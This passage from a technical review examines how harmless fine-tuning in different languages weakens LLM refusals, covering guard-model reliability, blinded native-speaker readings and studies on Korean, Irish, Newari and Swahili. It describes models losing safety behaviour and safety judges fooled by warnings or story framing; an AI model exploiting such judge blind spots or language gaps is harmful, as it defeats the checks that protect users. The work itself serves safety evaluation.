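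The paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning. Its scores may therefore be weak evidence of how much safety a well-trained chat model would lose. The differences between seeds are still informative.

The training data affected safety more than the training process did. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, it complied with harmful requests much less often than when they used the original answers. After one epoch on the Dolly questions, it complied less often than the starting model. Training on a model's own answers is a useful control because any loss of safety it causes can't come from unfamiliar answers.

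Results from a commercial fine-tuning service are harder to interpret. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, compliance fell below the starting rate. According to the service's log, OpenAI evaluated the new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the team. The researchers suspect that OpenAI also adds safety measures during or after training, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of the data.

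Repeated training is practical for a small open model. Nikkumbh and colleagues ran most of their fine-tuning on a laptop, at about 78 minutes per run. With three seeds, the Korean flagged rate rose by 14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points. The rise was clear in every run, but it varied by 3.8 points between seeds, so a single run could not have shown that one dataset was three points worse than another.

### Check the judge in each language

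A guard makes two kinds of error: it misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. Suppose that a share $h$ of the answers is harmful, that the guard misses a share $m$ of those, and that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The flagged rate is then

$$F=(1-m)\,h+f\,(1-h)$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same before and after fine-tuning, the change in the flagged rate is

$$\Delta F=(1-m-f)\,\Delta h$$

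A guard whose error rates stay constant therefore understates any real change, by different amounts in different languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a small multilingual guard missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 4.6% in English. Even with no false alarms, a real increase of 10 points in the rate of harmful answers would be measured as 7.8 points in Hindi and 9.5 in English. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had done less damage in Hindi.

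A guard can overstate a change only if its error rates differ between the two models' answers. Fine-tuning can cause this by changing how a model writes. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting answers as stories had almost no effect on human verdicts but raised the share of unsafe answers that one judge missed by 24 percentage points. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding one sentence to an answer flipped 8% to 20% of some judges' verdicts, although at least one guard was immune. Fine-tuning may well also change how often a model apologizes, and *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that an apologetic opening shifted the preferences of nine of eleven judges by more than 2%.

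*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's answers did worse on another's, so a judge's record on other models is weak evidence that it will score a newly fine-tuned one correctly. A judge that works in English also may not work in other languages, yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes multilingual studies that relied on reliability figures from English tests.

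A judge model that knows a language well may still be poor at judging safety in it. In a comparison of judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Tiny Aya scored best on a Korean knowledge test and worst at judging safety in Korean. A language's resource level is also a poor guide to how often a judge will agree with human readers. In the joint government exercise, the automatic judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. Vij and colleagues found that the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the model explained what the test would require and added legal cautions. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reader rejected it.

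Before scoring their runs, Nikkumbh and colleagues labeled 120 answers, about 30 per language, without seeing the guard's verdicts. They required the guard to agree with 80% of their labels. Qwen3Guard, the guard they chose, passed in English and Chinese, just passed in Korean with 24 out of 30, and failed in Swahili. Cohen's kappa was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili. Three other judges all failed in Korean. With only 30 answers, a score of 24 is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 61% to 92%, so a team that plans to rely on a guard in one language should label more.

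The labels should also distinguish refusals from failures to answer, as Shen and colleagues did. Nawal and colleagues audited non-harmful answers from four smaller models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were genuine refusals, and just over half cited language difficulties or were useless.

### Judge answers directly or translate them first

If no judge is reliable in a language, a team can translate the answers into English and use an English judge. Hawkins and colleagues did this for all their non-English tests. They argued that a reader can usually tell whether a model complied even if the translation is imperfect. Native speakers checked 100 translated answers per language and found that the meaning was preserved in 99% for Hindi, at least 91% for Chinese, Greek, Spanish, Portuguese and Danish, and 74% for Irish and Tagalog. Irish has the lowest resource level of the eight,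 so translation was less reliable in a language where an English judge would be most useful.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, judged answers directly in ten languages because this was more accurate in their preliminary experiments, though they do not report by how much. Their judge was GPT-4o, which is much larger than most guard models, so the result may not hold for a small guard. It also may not hold for a language that GPT-4o handles less well.

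Whether answers are judged in their original language or in translation can change the result. Nawal and colleagues judged the same answers both ways in lower-resource languages, and the two verdicts agreed on 72% to 95% of answers, depending on the test. When they added a second translation system for Igbo and Swahili, all three verdicts agreed on only 60% to 86%.

In the Tiny Aya study, the guard flagged 6.2% of the Swahili answers before fine-tuning, and the rate barely changed afterward. Nikkumbh and colleagues then translated the unflagged answers into English and ran the guard on them again. This brought the flagged rate to 17.9% for the starting model and to between 25.1% and 29.2% for the three fine-tuned models, which is 7 to 11 points higher than the starting model. Nobody checked the translations, and rechecking only unflagged answers can only add flags, so these rates are not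 reliable estimates of harm. But the direct result is not good evidence that Swahili was unaffected, especially since the share of harmful Swahili requests that the model refused fell by 9.3 points.

If native speakers have confirmed that a judge works in the language, judging the answers directly is better because it avoids translation errors. Otherwise, a team should score each answer both in the original language and in translation, and have a native speaker read the ones where the verdicts differ.

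### Have native speakers read the answers blind

In a blinded reading, the reader isn't told which model wrote each answer. Otherwise, a reader who expects fine-tuning to do damage may judge the fine-tuned model more harshly. Blinding is rarely perfect, since fine-tuning often changes the length of answers. The paper reports that the author who did its first blinded readings knew what result to expect and could often guess the model from an answer's length.

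That author was the first of four readers, and the other three were native Korean speakers from outside the team. All four read answers from the starting model and from the fine-tuned model trained with seed 42. The table shows how many answers each reader marked as unsafe before and after fine-tuning, and how many the guard flagged on the same prompts.

| Reader | Prompts | Reader: before / after | Guard: before / after | Reader's estimated rise over all 291 prompts |
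|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, sheet 1 | 94 | 1 / 5 | 2 / 11 | not estimated |
| First, sheet 2 | 145 | 5 / 11 | 6 / 18 | not estimated |
| Second | 225 | 11 / 28 | 13 / 54 | 6.0 points |
| Third | 150 | 26 / 52 | 12 / 53 | 10.4 points |
| Fourth | 150 | 12 / 39 | 12 / 53 | 9.6 points |

The raw counts for the three outside readers exaggerate the change because they read all 53 prompts for which the guard's verdict had changed, but only some of the other 238. The last column corrects for this by giving more weight to the prompts they read from the 238, which also represent the unread ones. On the same basis, the guard's rise was 14.1 points.

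The first reader also marked more answers as unsafe after fine-tuning, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The three outside readers each found a clear rise. The third reader was much stricter than the fourth, marking 26 of the starting model's answers as unsafe while the fourth marked 12, but their estimates of the rise differed by less than a point. Differences in strictness can largely cancel out when the same person reads both models' answers.

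Readers might still have recognized the fine-tuned model's style and been quicker to mark its answers as unsafe. To check this, the third and fourth readers also read answers to 40 English prompts. Neither reader marked more answers as unsafe after fine-tuning, and neither did the guard. This is some evidence against a general bias toward marking fine-tuned answers as unsafe, but 40 prompts are too few to rule out a small one.

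### What the Korean figures support

Averaged over three training seeds, the guard flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, a rise of 12.7 points (95% interval 8.9 to 16.7). This is strong evidence that the guard flags the fine-tuned model's answers more often. It doesn't establish that the share of harmful answers rose by 12.7 points, because the guard's error rates may also have changed. The interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation among training runs.

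The flagged rate includes answers that the guard labels "unsafe" or "controversial", its borderline category. When Nikkumbh and colleagues counted only the unsafe answers, the rate still rose from 2.7% to 12.7%. The rise also persisted when they removed all Korean text from the training data.

On harmless Korean prompts, the flagged rate rose 5.5 points, from 5.6% to 11.1%. If that increase came entirely from the guard's reaction to the new style, and the guard reacted equally strongly on harmful prompts, the real rise would be 12.7 minus 5.5, or 7.2 points. The interval, 2.0 to 12.4 points, still excludes zero. But 7.2 is neither a best estimate nor a firm lower limit. XSTest prompts look dangerous, and a model that refuses fewer of them will give more answers for the guard to flag. Some of those answers might be unsafe, but nobody has read them.

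The first reader's marks are more direct evidence that the guard's errors changed. On the first sheet, which used randomly chosen prompts, the guard flagged one of the 97 answers from the starting model that the reader considered safe, and six of the 89 from the fine-tuned model. The false alarm rate rose from about 1% to 7%, though these counts are small.

The outside readers' estimates of 6.0 to 10.4 points are the best evidence of how much harm increased. The right comparison is the guard's 14.1 points for the same training run, not the three-run average of 12.7. The readers confirmed between about 40% and 75% of the rise that the guard measured. That range comes from three people reading one model's answers in one language, so it isn't a reliable correction factor for other languages or models.

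The guard's overstatement doesn't explain why Korean changed more than English. Korean rose 11.8 points more than English on harmful prompts, while on harmless prompts the difference was 1.7 points, which is compatible with zero. This contrast has the firmest statistical basis of all the Korean results because the team registered it in advance and found it again in both later training runs.

### A second model

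Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the main experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The share of answers to harmful Korean prompts that the guard flagged rose even more than before, from 19.2% to 40.3%, while the English share again barely changed. But the share flagged among answers to harmless Korean prompts also rose, by 13.1 points. If that increase were all error, the same error would account for more than half of the rise on harmful prompts.

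The readers disagreed about Granite. The first marked 83 of 150 answers as unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 after. The second marked 9 of 75 before and 14 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The third and fourth, who read answers to about 50 of those 75 prompts, both found a clear rise, from 9 to 20 and from 7 to 15. The first reader also seems to have used a different standard. Of 100 Granite answers that all four readers read, the first marked 57 as unsafe and the others marked between 20 and 29.

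The team concludes that the Granite rise is likely but not established. More readers would help, but they would first need to agree on what counts as unsafe. Vij and colleagues had the same problem with borderline answers, such as a detailed factual description of a crime. They recommend that several people check the same answers, discuss borderline cases, and agree on written guidance.

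## Judging a fine-tune on a low-resource language

Hawkins and colleagues describe their experiment as the first comprehensive study of how harmless fine-tuning in different languages affects safety. The training language often made a large difference, but fine-tuning on the rarer languages did no more damage overall than fine-tuning on the common ones, and in two of the six models it seems to have done less. The evidence is weakest for Irish, the lowest-resourced language in the study, because its training data contained the most translation errors.

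### The same examples in nine languages

Starting from the Dolly collection, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 1,000 English prompts and answers. The researchers read them to make sure none concerned safety, and Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Every version therefore has the same content, apart from translation errors.

The team fine-tuned six models separately on each language: Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). It trained each model with LoRA for one epoch, using three random seeds, and then repeated everything with three epochs. It tested every resulting model on SORRY-Bench, in English and in the training language, and averaged the results over the seeds. The table summarizes how compliance changed in five of the models after one epoch.

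| Starting model | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Sharp rise after every language except Irish | Sharp rise in every language except Irish |
| Gemma-3-4B | Almost no change after English, usually a fall after other languages | Sharp rises, the largest about fourfold (Portuguese) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Rise after every language | Mixed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rise after every language | Rise in English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish only |
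| Qwen3-0.6B | Fall after every language except Chinese | Fall in every language except Chinese |

Qwen3-4B, the sixth model, generally complied less in English after fine-tuning.

After one epoch of fine-tuning on harmless Portuguese data, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Most copies of the model fine-tuned on other languages complied with harmful English requests less often than the original model did. A team that repeated only its English safety test could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

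Conversely, testing only in the training language can miss safety damage in other languages. After training on Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 13.7% of the harmful requests in Hindi, down from 23.0%, but its compliance rate in English rose from 34.5% to 50.5%.

The Qwen models' lower compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning is not good evidence that they became safer. Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2% of the harmful English requests before any fine-tuning, so it had little safety behavior to lose. After training on Hindi, the rate was 36.5% in English and 4.8% in Hindi, but the model also complied with fewer harmless English requests. Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as a sign of collapse. Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern after training on Irish, Portuguese and Spanish. When the team extended training to five epochs, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero across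 the models in the study, probably because they could answer very little by then.

By contrast, Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmless requests barely changed while its compliance with harmful ones often doubled, so it had not simply become more likely to answer requests of any kind.

General ability did not reliably predict safety either. Higher scores on a short test of general knowledge tended to accompany more harmful compliance in Gemma-3-1B but less in Llama-3.2-1B. A good score on an ability test is therefore not a substitute for repeating the safety test.

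### Subtracting the effect of English training

The effect of the training language is the difference in behavior between a model fine-tuned on that language and a copy fine-tuned on English, when both are tested in the same language. In one example the team selected, a user asks Llama-3.2-1B in English for the most covert place in London to commit a murder. With all three seeds, the copies trained on English refused and those trained on Chinese answered.

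The compliance rates allow the same comparison over the whole test. Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the harmful English requests at the start, 65.5% after training on English and 76.8% after training on Hindi. The extra harm from Hindi is

$$(76.8-30.2)-(65.5-30.2)=46.6-35.3=11.3\ \text{points}$$

English training alone caused 35.3 of the 46.6 points, or about three quarters of the rise.

Hawkins and colleagues also trained three of the models at a milder setting, with a LoRA scaling ratio of 2 instead of 8. The table shows compliance with harmful English requests at both settings. The last two columns show the comparison that isolates the effect of language, in percentage points.

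| Starting model (rate before) | Setting | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi | Portuguese minus English | Hindi minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (30.2%) | Mild | 44.1% | 36.8% | 44.8% | −7.3 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B (30.2%) | Strong | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% | +6.5 | +11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (34.5%) | Mild | 35.0% | 42.1% | 43.0% | +7.1 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (34.5%) | Strong | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% | +11.1 | +12.1 |
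| Qwen3-0.6B (83.2%) | Mild | 66.8% | 68.6% | 46.0% | +1.8 | −20.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (83.2%) | Strong | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% | +2.7 | −33.3 |

In Gemma-3-1B, the extra harm from training on Hindi rather than English almost disappears at the mild setting, and Portuguese does less harm than English. Training on any of the three languages still makes the model less safe.

Part of the 11.3-point gap may also be luck. The team chose Hindi for this comparison because it had produced the highest English compliance rate in Gemma-3-1B at the strong setting. The largest of several noisy results tends to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

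The Llama-3.2-1B results are better evidence that the training language can matter. The team did not choose Portuguese and Hindi for their effect on this model, and both did more harm than English at both settings. At the mild setting, English training raised compliance by only half a point, while Portuguese raised it by 7.6 points and Hindi by 8.5. But both languages are at level 4 of the resource scale, so these results don't show that rarer languages are worse. If the difference is real, it comes from training this model on a language other than English.

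The smaller gaps could be due to differences between random seeds. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared sets of three models that differed only in their training seed. Harmful compliance within a set differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If Gemma and Llama varied by the typical amount, a gap between two three-seed averages would need to be roughly 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The Llama gaps are large enough, but the 0.7-point Gemma gap isn't. If the models varied as much as the worst case, the gap would need to be about 25 points, and only the fall in Qwen3-0.6B after strong Hindi training would be large enough.

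The strong setting is not unusual. Hawkins and colleagues estimate how strongly LoRA changes a model by multiplying the scaling ratio by the learning rate. For the strong setting, this gives 8 × 0.00005, or 0.0004. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh and colleagues used a ratio of only 2 but a learning rate of 0.0002, which gives the same product. A low scaling ratio therefore doesn't guarantee mild training.

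The effect of the training language may also depend on model size. Hawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the English and Hindi data with the lower ratio. Both fine-tunes raised its compliance in English, but training on English raised it more than training on Hindi, the reverse of what happened in Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less after fine-tuning, as the smaller ones had. A team can't assume that the extra harm from a language will have the same size, or even the same direction, in another model.

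### Larger ratios and missing comparisons

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training on other languages typically amplifies the effect of training on English. In two-thirds of cases, compliance changed by a larger factor when a model was trained and tested in another language than when it was trained and tested in English. This comparison changes both the training language and the test language. It also uses ratios, which tend to be larger when the starting rate is low, as it usually was outside English.

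Gemma-3-1B at the strong setting shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Trained and tested in | Before | After | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% | 65.5% | 35.3 | 2.2 |
| Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% | 42.6 | 3.4 |
| Hindi | 16.6% | 42.0% | 25.4 | 2.5 |

Portuguese looks worse than English by both ratio and points. Hindi looks worse than English by ratio but better by points, and the Hindi model ended up complying with a much smaller share of requests than the English model.

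Neither measure isolates the effect of the training language. That would require testing the English-trained model in Hindi and Portuguese, but the team tested each model only in English and in its own training language. The fourfold rise in Gemma-3-4B has the same limitation, because that model's compliance in Portuguese might also have risen after training on English, even though its compliance in English barely changed.

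These local tests also show that milder training does not always protect people who use the new language. With the lower scaling ratio, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Portuguese was 42.5%, compared with 60.3% in the strong setting. In Hindi, however, it was 43.3%, slightly higher than in the strong setting.

### Did rarer languages do more damage?

If rarity made fine-tuning more harmful, compliance should have risen most after training on the lowest-resourced languages. To check, Hawkins and colleagues took the ratio of compliance after fine-tuning to compliance before it,

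$$R_\ell=\frac{C_{\ell,\ \text{after}}}{C_{\ell,\ \text{start}}}$$

for each training language $\ell$, and compared it with the language's resource level. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rarity hypothesis predicts a negative correlation, since lower levels should go with larger rises.

| Starting model | Tested in the training language | Tested in English |
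|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.702 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.840 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.451 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.225 | −0.113 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.615 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.563 |

Eleven of the 12 correlations are positive, so compliance generally rose more, or fell less, after training on better-resourced languages. Only the local results for Gemma-3-1B (p = 0.035) and Llama-3.2-1B (p = 0.005) are statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for 12 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.004. The results don't support the rarity hypothesis, and they are only weak evidence that rare languages are safer to train on. Each correlation rests on only nine languages, and other differences between those languages could explain the pattern.

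The most obvious confounder is how well the model writes each language. To comply with a harmful request in Irish, a model must understand the request and produce a usable answer. A thousand training examples might be enough to improve its Portuguese, which it already knows fairly well, but too few to make it competent in Irish. Compliance would then rise more in Portuguese even if fine-tuning weakened refusals equally in both languages. The English tests largely avoid this problem because all six models can write English. None of the correlations in those tests is significant.

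A developer's support for a language may matter more than how much text exists in it. Hawkins and colleagues write that each model is advertised as supporting all nine languages. But Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), the model card for that family, lists only eight officially supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. The study includes four of these, and they are exactly the four in which the local compliance of Llama-3.2-3B rose. If the four rises had been spread at random among the nine languages, the chance of that match would be 1 in 126. Chinese is the most informative case because it is at the top of the resource scale but not on Meta's list, and compliance did not rise in it. This pattern was noticed after the fact in one model, so it is a reason to record official support in future studies, but not yet an explanation.

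Scoring may also be a problem, because the team translated the answers into English before judging them, and the translations were least accurate for Irish and Tagalog. The ratio would be unaffected if translation hid the same share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning, but it would change if fine-tuning made a model's Irish easier or harder to translate.

### The faulty Irish data

Native speakers checked a tenth of the training examples in each language. They rated 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate and another 26% partly accurate. In every other language, they rated at most 2% inaccurate, although 39% of the Tagalog examples were only partly accurate. If the Irish sample was representative, about 170 of the 1,000 Irish examples were inaccurate.

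Irish was the only language at level 2, so the study can't separate the effects of its rarity from those of bad data. It was also the only language that didn't sharply raise compliance in Gemma-3-1B, which pushes that model's correlation upward. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the poor translations might explain the low compliance of the models trained on Irish. They don't report the correlations without Irish.

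The Irish data seems to have affected the models' language skills unusually strongly. The team measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in each language. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Only training on Irish consistently produced a marked change. The Gemma and Qwen models became better at predicting Irish, while the Llama models became worse. If a Llama model complies with fewer harmful requests in Irish after this training, that may be because it has lost some of its Irish.

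A team with similar data could fine-tune another copy of the model on English examples, after deliberately introducing errors into the same share of answers. If that copy's safety behavior changed in the same way, the errors would be the more likely cause. Paying native speakers to correct 1,000 examples would be even better.

Even with perfect Irish translations, the nine languages would cover only levels 2 to 5 of the resource scale, and most languages are at level 0.

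### Newari and two invented languages

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) studied languages with even fewer resources. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 chat model on harmless instructions in Newari, a language of Nepal with very little digital text, and in two invented languages they derived from Newari and English. The training data was a translation of about 52,000 Alpaca examples, far more than Hawkins and colleagues used. Preliminary tests indicated that the model did not recognize any of the three languages before fine-tuning.

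After fine-tuning, the Llama models gave unsafe answers to 28–44% of 100 harmful requests in English and 44–67% in the language they had just learned. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 4,000 examples gave unsafe answers to 7% in English and 31% in the new language. Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that teaching a model a new language is enough to break its safety training, even when the data is harmless.

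The experiment can't support that conclusion because it lacks two necessary comparisons. Upadhayay and Behzadan don't report compliance rates for the starting models, so nobody can calculate how much compliance rose. They also didn't fine-tune a copy on the original English examples. Qi and colleagues found that a single epoch of English Alpaca weakened refusals in both models they tested, so three epochs of it might well have produced much of the harm that Upadhayay and Behzadan found in English.

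The comparison between the new languages and English varies the language of the prompt. It shows that a model fine-tuned on Newari was less safe in Newari than in English, but it doesn't show whether training on Newari did more damage than training on English would have. "Erosion" may also be the wrong word for the new languages, because a model that could not read Newari had no Newari refusals to lose. Fine-tuning taught it to understand requests and write answers in a language for which it had no safety training, which fits the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

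In one closer comparison, Upadhayay and Behzadan included translations between English and the new language in the training data. Unsafe answers in English rose from 32% to 44% when the new language was Newari, and from 28% to 42% when it was the language derived from Newari. Unsafe answers in the new languages did not rise significantly. Many teams include translation examples when they teach a model a language, so this result is worth checking with more than one model. The study gives only one result for each combination of data, and differences between random seeds can be as large as these rises.

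The experiments show that a model can become fluent enough in a very rare language to give harmful answers in it without learning to refuse harmful requests in that language. A team that has taught a model Newari therefore needs to test its safety in Newari, whatever the English results are.

### Korean safety fell without Korean training data

A fine-tune can also damage safety in a language that isn't in the training data. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples in one language weakened refusals in all nine languages they tested. Their data was deliberately harmful, so the result doesn't show what harmless data would do. *Lost in Refusal* gives direct evidence on the effect of harmless data.

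Poor Korean data was an obvious possible cause of the drop in Korean safety that Nikkumbh and colleagues had found in Tiny Aya. Seven of the 30 Korean training examples they checked failed, and an attempt to filter out the bad ones did not fix the problem. So they replaced the Korean training data with more English and Chinese. They also trained separate copies of the model on each language alone.

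Before training, the guard flagged 5.2% of answers to harmful Korean requests. The table shows how much that share rose after training, averaged over three seeds. The guard overstated the rise in the main experiment, so the figures are more useful for comparing the runs than for estimating harm.

| Training data | Examples | Rise in Korean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Korean and Chinese | 1,800 | 12.7 points | 8.9 to 16.7 |
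| English and Chinese | 1,747 | 13.2 points | 9.4 to 17.2 |
| Korean only | 600 | 11.2 points | 7.3 to 15.1 |
| Chinese only | 600 | 11.6 points | 7.9 to 15.5 |
| English only | 600 | 8.0 points | 4.8 to 11.3 |

Removing the Korean examples made no detectable difference. The result was similar for IBM's Granite model, where the rise was 21.1 points with Korean data and 19.5 without it. Machine-made training examples weren't necessary for a rise either. When Tiny Aya was trained on 519 examples that people had written or edited, the flagged share of its Korean answers still rose by 9.4 points.

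The single-language runs include a model trained only on English and tested in another language, a comparison missing from the study by Hawkins and colleagues. Korean training raised the flagged share by 11.2 points. English training raised it by 8.0, more than two-thirds as much, so the extra rise from training on Korean was 3.2 points.

The English-trained model would have passed a safety test in English. Its flagged share rose by only about 0.4 points there, 7.6 points less than in Korean. The Chinese-trained model also worsened by 7.9 points more in Korean than in Chinese. In these runs, the measured damage depended more on the test language than on the training language.

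The training language still had some effect. A mixed set of 519 English, Korean and Chinese examples raised the Korean share by 4.6 points more than the 600 English examples did (interval 1.4 to 7.8). The team planned that comparison after seeing the English-only result for one seed, so it is exploratory. Korean is also a level 4 language that the model already supported, so the extra damage might be larger or smaller for a language the model barely supports.

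To judge a fine-tune on Hausa in the same way, a team would test the starting model, the Hausa-trained copy and a matching copy trained on English in both languages, which gives six compliance rates. If both trained copies became less safe in Hausa by the same amount, changing the language of the data would not solve the problem. If only the Hausa-trained copy did, that would suggest the Hausa data was responsible, though the team would still need to rule out bad translations and a gain in fluency as the cause.

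The team should repeat the comparison at more than one training strength, as the Gemma results suggest, and shouldn't assume that less training is safer. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that halving Tiny Aya's learning rate reduced the Korean rise only from 14.1 to 13.1 points. Halving the number of epochs increased it to 21.0, and doubling them reduced it to 11.3. Each setting was run with only one seed, so these results don't establish a trend.

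### Fewer refusals in Swahili

Among the untrained languages, the increase in the flagged share did not track resource level. After the main fine-tune, the share rose by 9.4 points in Javanese, which Deng and colleagues had classed as low-resource, and by 8.1 in Vietnamese, which they had classed as high-resource, compared with 12.7 in Korean. In Bengali, also classed as low-resource, it rose by 5.6 points, and the rise became clear only after the team allowed longer answers. Nobody has checked the guard in Javanese, Vietnamese or Bengali.

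Swahili was also absent from the training data. As the team had predicted, refusals in Swahili fell in both later training runs. On average, the model's refusal rate for harmful Swahili requests fell from 50.9% to 41.6%. That 9.3-point drop is close to the drops in Korean (10.3) and Chinese (8.1), which were in the training data, and larger than the one in English (5.3).

Refusals fell by an average of 4.9 points in six other untrained languages, but the estimates for Arabic and Bengali rose slightly. After training on the examples that people had written or edited, Swahili refusals fell by only 2.6 points, which is compatible with no change. The loss may therefore depend on the training examples as well as the model.

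It is also unclear how dangerous the lost Swahili refusals are. The guard model, which also counted the refusals, flagged almost the same share of Swahili answers as before fine-tuning, but it was unreliable in Swahili and nobody on the team reads the language.

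## Judging a model adapted to a new language by continued pretraining

The fine-tunes described so far used pairs of instructions and answers, which barely exist in many languages. The Aya dataset, a large multilingual collection, has only 472 human-annotated examples in Burmese. A team that wants a chat model to work in such a language often trains it on raw text instead, then tries to recover its chat skills. Training on raw text can badly damage a model's ability to follow instructions. It is less clear whether it also weakens refusals, because the main studies measured toxic text or overall safety scores, and none compared a rare language with a common one.

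### From raw text to a chat model

The usual first step is vocabulary expansion, which means adding tokens for the new language, as Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They added 10,000 tokens for each language. Most models have few tokens for rare languages, so they split words into many fragments and process each one. Without new tokens, Qwen2.5 needs about 3.5 times as many steps to process Amharic text.

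The model then learns to use the new tokens through continued pretraining, here on 500 million tokens of web text. Conversations for a chat model are normally formatted with a template that marks which words are the user's and which are the model's. Web text has no user or model turns, so the team removed the template for this stage.

The last step restores chat ability, and there are two common ways to do it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, start from the base model, the version that has had no chat or safety training. They train it on raw text, which changes its weights from $\theta_{\text{base}}$ to $\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta_{\text{base}}$. They then add the difference between the developer's chat model and base model, which they call the chat vector:

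$$(\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta_{\text{base}})+(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}})=\theta_{\text{chat}}+\delta_{\text{base}}$$

This needs a published base model, which some developers withhold. Yamaguchi and colleagues' method, ElChat, trains the chat model directly and then merges the result with the original. If the merge is a weighted average and the trained model has weight $\alpha$, the result is

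$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{chat}}+\delta_{\text{chat}})=\theta_{\text{chat}}+\alpha\,\delta_{\text{chat}}$$

ElChat uses a slightly different average, but a simple weighted average gave similar results. It also restores the original values for the template's markers.

Both methods add a change learned from raw text to the safety-trained weights. The chat vector method adds the full change that the base model learned, while merging adds only part of the change that the chat model learned. Either change may interfere with the weights that produce refusals.

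### Training on raw text is the risky step

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They trained only the top two and bottom two layers, along with the parts that convert tokens to and from the model's internal values. The table gives averages over the seven languages, and higher scores are better. The instruction test is in English, and the other three are translated into the new language.

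| Model | Version | Following instructions | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | ImplicitHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original chat model | 70% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| | Raw text, original vocabulary | 37% | 53% | 14% | 14% |
| | Raw text, expanded vocabulary | 40% | 56% | 20% | 18% |
| | ElChat | 54% | 56% | 16% | 15% |
| | Chat vector | 39% | 56% | 22% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original chat model | 73% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
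| | Raw text, original vocabulary | 30% | 46% | 14% | 15% |
| | Raw text, expanded vocabulary | 34% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| | ElChat | 47% | 37% | 15% | 13% |
| | Chat vector | 38% | 25% | 19% | 16% |

Instruction-following fell by about half even without new tokens, so vocabulary expansion was not the main cause. The drop was smaller in the larger and newer Qwen3-14B, adapted to three of the languages, where instruction-following fell from 65% to about 55%. The team did not test refusals. Models learn to refuse in the same later stages of training in which they learn to follow instructions, so training on raw text could plausibly weaken refusals too, though a model could lose one skill and keep the other.

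Merging recovered 13 to 14 points of instruction-following. It also fully restored Qwen2.5's score on English math problems but only partly restored Llama's. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the original Llama won about 34% of comparisons, while the adapted versions won about 2%, with or without merging. A team that merges its model therefore can't assume it has recovered everything the chat model learned.

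### Why the safety scores rose

The adapted models scored higher than the original chat models on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, and merging lowered their scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat the higher scores as better safety, and they attribute the drop after merging to the original chat model, which had the lowest scores.

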